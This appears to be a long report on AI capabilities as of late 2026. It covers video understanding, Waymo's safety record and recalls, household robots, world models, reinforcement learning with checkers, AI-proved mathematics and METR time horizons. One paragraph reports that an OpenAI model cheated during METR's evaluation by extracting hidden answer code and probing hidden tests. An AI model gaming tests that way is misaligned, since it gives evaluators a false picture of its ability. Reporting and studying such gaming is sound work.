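The evidence needed to answer a question about a half-hour video may be on screen for only a second or two. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) scores related questions as a group, which rewards consistent understanding more than scattered correct answers. Human experts scored 90.7, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best commercial model tested, scored 49.4. Every model did best at gathering facts from different parts of a video, worse on the order of events, and worst on complex reasoning.

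Models may miss a brief event because they never receive it. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, models that could not take video directly got at most 500 still frames. For the longest clip, at 28 minutes, that is one frame every 3.4 seconds, and the software also shrank each frame, which removed detail. GPT-6 Astra's score on the video questions rose from 34% with 10 frames to 45% with 100 and 52% with 500. Three other models gained only 6 to 9 points over the same range, so a shortage of frames does not explain all the errors.

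### Social reasoning or seeing?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. In a classic test, Anna puts her chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves it to a cupboard while she is away. To predict that Anna will look in the drawer, one has to keep her belief separate from the facts.

Language models handle many such stories well. Strachan and colleagues reported in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) that GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs and indirect requests, but did worse at recognising a faux pas. However, *Video-Only ToM* (2026) describes success on written tests as often unstable and easily disrupted.

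Results are worse with film than with text. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), a survey, reports that models did worse than people on MOMENTS, a set of questions about characters in short films. But as *CoMMET* (2026) points out, most written tests concentrate on beliefs, whereas MOMENTS covers seven kinds of mental state. The lower scores on film could therefore come from harder social questions. A clean comparison would give models and people the same scenes both as film and as a full written account.

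Without that comparison, the best evidence comes from the failures on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which suggest that the problem is mostly perception. Of the failures on theory-of-mind questions, 39% came from a missed cue and 22% from misidentifying an object, person or role. Only 23% came from misreading someone's intentions, feelings or relationships. One question asks who will be served next at an ice-cream stand. GPT-6 Astra chose a woman who, according to the official answer, was already being served. The model can presumably reason about queues, but it misread who was at the front of this one.

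The gains from tools support the same explanation. Cropping and enlarging an image adds no knowledge about people, yet scores on theory-of-mind questions rose from 32% to 49%, a gain of 16 points compared with about 12 across all questions. Some of that gain may come from the additional reasoning. Even with tools, the models failed about half of the theory-of-mind questions, so better access to the image has not been enough.

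### Whose answers count as correct

Nobody asked the people in these photographs and videos what they were thinking. For example, the official answer to a question about who is paying least attention in a meeting is a woman who is looking down, but she could have been taking notes. If the annotators have similar backgrounds, they may agree because they interpret faces and manners in the same way, and a model that interprets them differently would lose marks without necessarily being wrong.

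Guo and colleagues largely accept this. They reply that requiring reviewers to be unanimous removes questions that reviewers interpret differently, but they concede that agreement within a narrow group does not make an inference universal. They therefore treat the theory-of-mind scores as measuring agreement with the annotators, not the truth about the people shown. The same doubt applies to the human score of 93.1%, because they also call the 20 people who took the test annotators. If these people came from the same provider as the question writers, a more varied group might score lower.

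The objection does not explain the overall gap, though. Without the 110 social questions, people would score about 94% and GPT-6 Astra about 56%, almost the same difference as before. Most of the remaining questions concern physical facts, such as whether a diver can see a particular fish. Their official answers can still be wrong, since reviewers saw only the image, but culture affects them much less.

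*Spot the ball* tests social inference using photographs of football, basketball and volleyball matches from which the researchers have removed the ball. The solver has to work out where the ball was from the players' posture and gaze, and the original photograph shows its actual position.

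## Seeing and acting in the physical world

A system that wrongly guesses where the ball was in a sports photograph only loses a mark, but if the software driving a car misjudges where a ball is rolling, the car may hit the child who runs after it. The software must also decide quickly. At 30 miles per hour a car covers about 13 metres a second, so it travels more than three metres if the software takes an extra quarter of a second.

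Acting also changes what a system sees. When a car turns, everything in its cameras' view shifts, and the software has to separate the car's own motion from that of other road users. A robot's hand tends to hide the object it is reaching for. In the simulated tests of *MobileManiBench* (2026), a robot succeeded 7.9% of the time with only a colour camera on its head, and 28.2% of the time with fuller images from its head and wrist.

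One mistake can also lead to more. Suppose a robot has learned a 100-step task by copying a human operator and has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step. If it always recovers at once, it makes 0.1 mistakes per task on average. But a mistake may put its hand somewhere the operator's hand never went, so its training doesn't cover what to do next. If it then goes wrong at every remaining step, the average rises to about 5. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps.

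A robot that fails to pick up a sponge can try again, so pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, is a reasonable measure for that job. It is not a reasonable measure for picking up an egg, because the robot can't try again if it breaks the egg.

### How a driverless car decides what to do

Driving is the most mature case, and most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars are at Level 4 on the industry's automation scale, so they need no human supervision under certain conditions, such as within a particular area. Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere in any conditions, do not exist yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

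The software of a typical driverless car repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the surroundings. Cameras pick up colours, signs and signals, radar measures distance and speed, and lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light.
2. The software combines these measurements into a scene model, which records the position, size and speed of each object and where the lanes are.
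3. It predicts several ways in which each road user might move next.
4. It compares possible paths for the car and chooses one that avoids likely collisions, obeys the rules and makes progress.

If a cyclist is coming up behind a parked van, a self-driving car's software might estimate a 70% chance that she will swing out and a 30% chance that she will wait. It would slow the car even if the chance of her swinging out were only 5%, because hitting her would be much worse than losing a few seconds. Some newer systems use one large network trained to do several of these steps together, such as predicting what the cyclist will do and deciding whether to slow down.

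Lidar gives the car an advantage over a multimodal model that has only a photograph. Lidar would have directly measured how far the light bulb was hanging behind the bald man.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), published by IIHS in July, is the main independent comparison. It counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo publishes its own, larger comparison, using a method from the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

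| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, to December 2024 | 271 million, to June 2026 |
| Crashes counted | those a reasonable person would report to the police | those with any reported injury |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 0.67 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The hard part was comparing the driverless cars' crash rate with that of human drivers, because driverless car companies had to report even trivial contact during the IIHS study, whereas people don't report about half of all crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' accounts of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted doubtful cases against Waymo. They calculated the human crash rate by dividing police-reported crashes in the same urban areas by official estimates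 of miles driven, leaving out freeways, where the driverless cars did not then operate.

Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. At each city's human rate, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes, three times the actual number, so driving mostly in safer cities does not explain Waymo's lower overall rate.

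Waymo uses police records too, but it raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

In San Francisco the choice of benchmark matters much more. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo's benchmark concentrates on the dense streets its cars use. Even against the lower figure, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 would be about half the human rate.

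The cars do best at avoiding crashes at intersections. In Waymo's data, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers over the same distance. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and in many such crashes a human driver hits the Waymo from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers driverless cars from all American operators and reports that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, they were the striking car about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often.

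The IIHS study had only three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether the cars were safer or more dangerous for them. Waymo's newer data has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

The overall crash rate is better evidence of driving ability than the injury rate, because a driverless car may have nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone.

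The IIHS study also recorded no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence because human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and a one in three chance of having none. Serious injuries are more informative. Over 271 million miles, Waymo reports about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. Insurance data partly corrects for the old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving new cars with modern safety features. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder comparison, but nobody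 knows how many miles they drive.

### Closed lanes, floods and remote help

These results apply to particular streets and weather. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, and its published comparison covers surface streets in five areas, none of which gets much snow. Waymo wrote in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) that its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that it was still working on snow.

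Robotaxis have had difficulty with flooding. On 18 November 2026, several got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, Waymo suspended rides before the next storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). A taxi driver might also have stayed at home during those storms, but many human drivers would have recognised the deep water and turned round.

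The cars can also get advice from people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars, which were giving over 400,000 rides a week. If every agent were busy around the clock, they could give an average of less than two minutes of help per ride. That is too little for the agents to be driving the cars, but it is enough for ten short answers, and we don't know how often the cars would get stuck without help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, asked seven companies how often their cars needed help, and all seven refused to disclose it. The report also describes a Waymo that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

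The most revealing failures occur when the rules of the road change temporarily. In June 2026 Waymo recalled over 3,800 cars because they might enter closed freeway construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past signs showing that a ramp was closed. The problem continued, and California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Three of the cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

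Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) covers two recalls. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo did not yet have a remedy. The second concerned hand signals. A car had been following an officer's directions when something blocked its view of the officer, and it had a collision. Federal investigators are also examining whether an earlier software update failed to stop the cars from illegally passing school buses, because most of the known violations happened after the update.

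Crash statistics miss most of these failures because the car usually doesn't hit anything. A self-driving car can have a much better crash record than people and still do things that few human drivers would do, such as driving into roadworks. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a fault in one is probably present in thousands. A correct fix can reach them all quickly, but the school bus and construction zone cases show that such a fix can be hard to find.

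### Robots that handle objects

A household robot has to touch objects in the right way, whereas a self-driving car mostly has to avoid touching them. The robot may need to grip a wet glass firmly enough to lift it but not so hard that it breaks, and it can't see how slippery the glass is.

The leading approach uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into movements. Developers usually start with a multimodal model trained on images and text from the web. People then control robots remotely through thousands of tasks while a computer records the images, the instructions and the positions of the robot's joints. The model learns to predict the operator's next movements, often a second or so at a time. The robot carries out some or all of those movements and takes new images, which the model uses to predict the next ones.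 Most developers train the model further on the particular robot and tasks they care about.

Further training still matters a great deal. *HEIR* (2026) reports that without it, existing open models often failed so badly at its household tasks that testing them would have been uninformative. After further training, three models attempted 20 tasks that involved picking things up and putting them down, with three tries at each, and succeeded on 68%, 60% and 37% of tries. The 37% was for π0.5, which its developer, Physical Intelligence, presented in 2025 as able to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. Both results can be true, because the robots, tasks and scoring differ, but π0.5's ability evidently doesn't transfer to every household job.

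How much robots' performance drops in unfamiliar conditions depends on what is unfamiliar. *DAM-VLA* (2026) changed the objects and backgrounds and added distracting items. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) swapped the objects in longer tasks such as clearing a table. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5 on whole tasks it had not been trained on, such as closing a laptop.

| Study | Setting | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
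|---|---|---|---|
| *DAM-VLA* | real robot | 91% | 82% |
| *Beyond Data Scaling* | real robot, share of steps completed | 87% (cleaning a table) | 83% |
| *MobileManiBench* | simulated moving robot | 60% | 28% |
| *Embodied Interpretability* | simulated arm | 0% to 100%, depending on the task | 24% |

Robots can now often handle a new object if they know the job. They do much worse when the job is new or when they have to move around an unfamiliar scene. Even on practised tasks, π0.5's results varied widely. It took meat off a grill every time but never fitted a square onto a peg.

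There are also reasons to be cautious about the high scores. *Beyond Data Scaling* gives partial credit on long tasks, so a robot that always completed three of four steps would score 75% without ever finishing a task. It ran each task only ten times, so one lucky success can raise that task's score by up to ten percentage points.

Success rates also leave out speed. An adult could do nearly all of these tasks in seconds and would rarely fail, which is presumably why robot researchers seldom measure a human baseline. A robot that needs five minutes to clear a table may be too slow for a restaurant but still useful elsewhere if nobody has to watch it. A fair comparison would report tasks completed per hour, breakages, and how many times a person had to step in.

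Company videos are much weaker evidence than any of these tests. A video can show the one good take out of fifty, play at several times normal speed, or be filmed in a kitchen where the robot has practised for weeks. A person may even be controlling the robot. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people remotely controlled some of what they did. A demonstration shows only that a robot, perhaps with human help, completed a task at least once. In a controlled test, researchers fix the tasks, the number of tries and the scoring in advance, and report the failures.

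### World models

A vision-language-action model goes directly from what it sees to what it does. A world model instead predicts what will happen next in a scene, usually given an action:

predicted next state = f(current state, action)

A robot can plan using a predictive model. It considers many possible sequences of movements and predicts where each would lead, which lets it test a bad idea without breaking anything. It picks the sequence whose outcome is closest to the goal, makes the first movement, then looks again and repeats the process. But each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate, and the robot may choose a sequence because the model wrongly predicts a good outcome.

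Some world models generate images, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025), which produces a scene that a user can move around in and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Such models could let robots and self-driving cars practise handling rare events at low cost. But a simulated scene can look convincing and still get the physics wrong, so a robot trained in it might learn to grip a glass too hard.

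Other world models predict only a compressed summary of the scene. One is V-JEPA 2, which was about as accurate as people at predicting whether simulated objects would touch. Meta trained it on over a million hours of internet video, then trained a version of it on about 62 hours of robot recordings. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that robot arms using this version picked up and placed objects in two laboratories new to the model, with success rates of 65% to 80%. However, the researchers had to supply photographs of the goals, and the robot took about 16 seconds to plan each action.

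### Is language training enough?

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, and Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, both argue that training on language will not produce physical understanding. LeCun proposed an alternative built around a world model in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), and Li made a similar case in *From Words to Worlds* (2025). Both have started companies that develop world models, so they have a commercial interest in being right.

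Some researchers doubt that a model can learn to act in the physical world from text alone, mainly because text leaves out most of what people know about that world. For example, people rarely write down how a full mug feels just before it spills. Training a model to predict text also rewards it for plausible sentences, without showing it the results of its actions.

LeCun also argues that a child can learn how objects behave from a few years of looking because sight carries much more information than words. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

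The comparison is weaker than it sounds because bytes are a poor measure of what a child can learn. Most of what the eye sends is repetitive, since a room looks nearly the same from one moment to the next. People who are blind from birth also understand solid objects well. But they learn by touching and moving things, so their example supports the idea that some physical experience is necessary.

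Text carries more information about the physical world than one might expect. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal numbers of models trained on text. Training on web data also seems to help robots. Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that RT-2, which built on a multimodal model, succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, though RT-2 was also much larger. But knowing facts about places and objects is very different from knowing how to handle an object, such as how hard to squeeze a banana.

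*Beyond Data Scaling* provides better evidence for LeCun and Li's basic claim. A multimodal model trained directly on the robot's tasks scored 78% on short, familiar ones, and pre-training it for action first raised this to 93%. On long tasks with unfamiliar objects, the extra stage raised the score from 48% to 83%. Learning from images and text had evidently left out something the robot needed, especially when conditions changed.

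It is less clear that the missing ingredient has to be a world model. The closest thing to a direct comparison is in *HEIR*, where Lingbot-VLA2, a vision-language-action model, succeeded 41 times out of 60 (68%). FastWAM, which belongs to a newer family of models that learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move, succeeded 36 times out of 60 (60%). That difference could easily be chance, and the two models had different training data. Both had learned from recordings of robots, and on present evidence that experience matters more than whether the model also predicts the scene.

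## Solving problems whose answers can be checked

AI has improved fastest on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where trying again is easy and a machine can tell whether each try worked. A program that fails a test does no damage, and a model can write another version within seconds. A robot practising with wine glasses, by contrast, will break some, and someone has to sweep up and set out new ones before it can try again.

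An answer is checkable if a quick, reliable procedure can tell whether it is right. No such procedure exists for a plan to rescue a failing firm, for example. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 are correct. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has collected unsolved mathematical problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. One is to fill a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns with 1s and −1s so that any two rows match in exactly half their positions. A computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly, because it only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows. But there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ possible grids, and nobody had found one that worked when Epoch AI listed the problem.

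### Training with automatic marking

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts its parameters according to how well each attempt went. For checkable problems, this works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, say 16.
2. A program marks each solution, giving 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
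3. The training software compares each mark with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write solutions like the ones above average and less likely to write solutions like the ones below.
5. It repeats this with a very large number of other problems.

In a widely used version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the adjustment depends mainly on this difference:

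mark − average mark for the same problem

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right solution counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, each one counts 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. They don't need worked solutions, so a model can learn methods that nobody has shown it.

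Epoch AI found signs that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Companies had targeted both subjects in training, and answers in both are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets a high score, which can include cheating. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its interim submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

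### Many tries and a good checker

A checker is also useful after training, because a model can make many attempts at a problem and keep only an answer that passes. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of success, the tries are independent, and the checker never makes a mistake. Then pass@60, the chance that at least one of 60 tries succeeds, is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

A model that fails 19 times out of 20 would therefore solve the problem about 95% of the time.

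Real tries are not independent, because a model has the same gaps in its knowledge on every try and tends to misread an unclear instruction in the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each try had independently had a 50% chance of success, six tries would have solved 98% of the tasks, but they solved only about two-thirds. Varying the instructions or using several models can make the tries less alike.

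The checker's mistakes also matter more as problems get harder. Suppose it accepts every right answer, but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. If a share p of all tries are right, then:

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If 5% of a system's attempts at a problem are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, then 84% of accepted answers are right. On a harder problem, where only 0.1% of attempts are right, just 9% of accepted answers are. More attempts don't raise this share, because they also produce more wrong answers that the checker accepts.

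Programmers usually check code with tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests didn't include. Mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean, which is stricter. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. It almost never accepts a faulty proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts at a very hard problem without its user having to sort through many wrong answers.

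Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If someone states a theorem about all even numbers but accidentally defines "even" so that no number qualifies, the theorem is trivially true and Lean will accept a proof of it. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

A checker can also guide the search for an answer. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent that proposes proof strategies and uses Lean to verify each step. The agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model rewrite programs, scores the results automatically, and gives the best ones back to the model to improve. Mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The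 AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8.

### Mathematics by December 2026

In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Since then, AI has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

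OpenAI released the largest batch of results, covering 372 math problems, on 6 October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

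The full solutions amount to about 6% of the problems OpenAI posed. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost about 17 times as much, or $1,700 to $17,000. That is still cheap for problems on which mathematicians had spent years. Some results cost far more. A month earlier, an OpenAI model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) puts the cost at millions of dollars.

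On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. It was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof but objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

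### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians have a formula for roughly how many primes lie below a number x, and the hypothesis limits how wrong the formula can be. The error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Its inputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and the zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1. If none of them has a real part above θ, the error is at most about x^θ, ignoring smaller factors. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that these zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would make the error as small as it can be.

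OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. There are roughly 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. The October result limits the error in the standard estimate of that number to about 10⁷⁰, while the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10⁴⁰.

Anthropic's Claude tried to solve the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but Anthropic reported that it made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of 1/2. Claude drew on decades of their research to raise this lower bound to 67.2%.

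On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. By his account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem and then steered the work towards a setting that might allow two ideas to be combined. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

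The finished proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. A person writing 1,000 lines a day would need 46 years, so software must have written nearly all of it. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library of theorems, confirmed within a day that the proof is correct.

People do not yet understand the argument well. TechSpot reports that Alpöge is still absorbing the mathematics it draws on. The AI also wrote a version in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he found it unreadable. He plans to write a proper account once he can simplify the argument.

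The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. The October results are better evidence of what AI can do alone, because OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Even then, the model did not have to find a problem worth solving or state it precisely.

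### Is it only search?

One objection to these results is that AI is searching without understanding. On this view, the model makes a huge number of guesses and succeeds mainly because the checker rejects the bad ones.

The objection was easier to believe in July 2026, when AI was in the news for refuting conjectures. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two refuted that month, the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture. One counterexample is enough to refute a general statement, as the number 2 refutes the claim that all primes are odd. An AI system can find a counterexample by searching, without understanding why it works.

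Later results don't fit this picture well. Only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, are counterexamples. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed open problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade. AI therefore relies on counterexamples no more than people do.

A search could also produce a general proof, but not by blind guessing. If a proof has 100 steps, with ten plausible choices at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results used only about 1 to 20 million tokens each, so the model must have been very good at choosing which steps to try.

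Experts who have studied the proofs disagree about how original they are, partly because the proofs differ. Mathematicians had expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn, who helped develop some of the techniques it uses, calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Roman Sauer found one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems, and he describes both solutions as "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

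Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find good approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her first reactions to OpenAI's proof. She found a strange recursive construction that was completely new to her, and the paper was so badly written that she could not read it without help from AI. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model to state two of the central claims properly, it did so by combining passages from all over the paper.

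This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the checker accounts for everything important in the models' success. A checker only tests a new construction, so something else has to produce it, and a system that can restate a scattered argument has understood at least part of its structure. But people who understand a proof can usually explain it, and these models often explain theirs very badly. Training may be part of the reason, since a proof checker does not test whether a person can follow the argument.

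The dispute matters little to someone who needs a correct answer and has a reliable way to check it. Without one, the AI has to notice its own mistakes, and success in mathematics is weaker evidence that it can do that.

### Software and research engineering

Programming is also easy to check, at least in part, and METR has the best-known measure of how difficult a programming task AI can handle. The measure, called a time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it because it is hard to tell from benchmark scores what a system can do in practice.

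METR uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts each task several times, and software marks the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

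chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 6 hours and 45 minutes.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it had reached 27 hours by November 2026. They had to add harder tasks because the old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Forecasters often extrapolate this growth in horizons. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

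The 27 hours in a 27-hour horizon refers to how long the work takes people, and models are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The professionals METR times don't know the project in advance, so METR compares their times with those of a new employee or freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less than 27 hours.

The figure is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated, not measured, how long those took humans. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, horizons would shift by a factor of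 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Tasks do not become steadily harder for AI as the time they take people increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

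Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam produced the estimates by converting an index of benchmark scores into horizons, which could account for part of the difference. But METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when testers judge the work as a whole instead of marking it automatically.

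Better models help people with research engineering. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered a single task with an unusually clear measure of success, the script's running time.

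Most software also has to be easy for other people to read and change. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether the person responsible for a project's code would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

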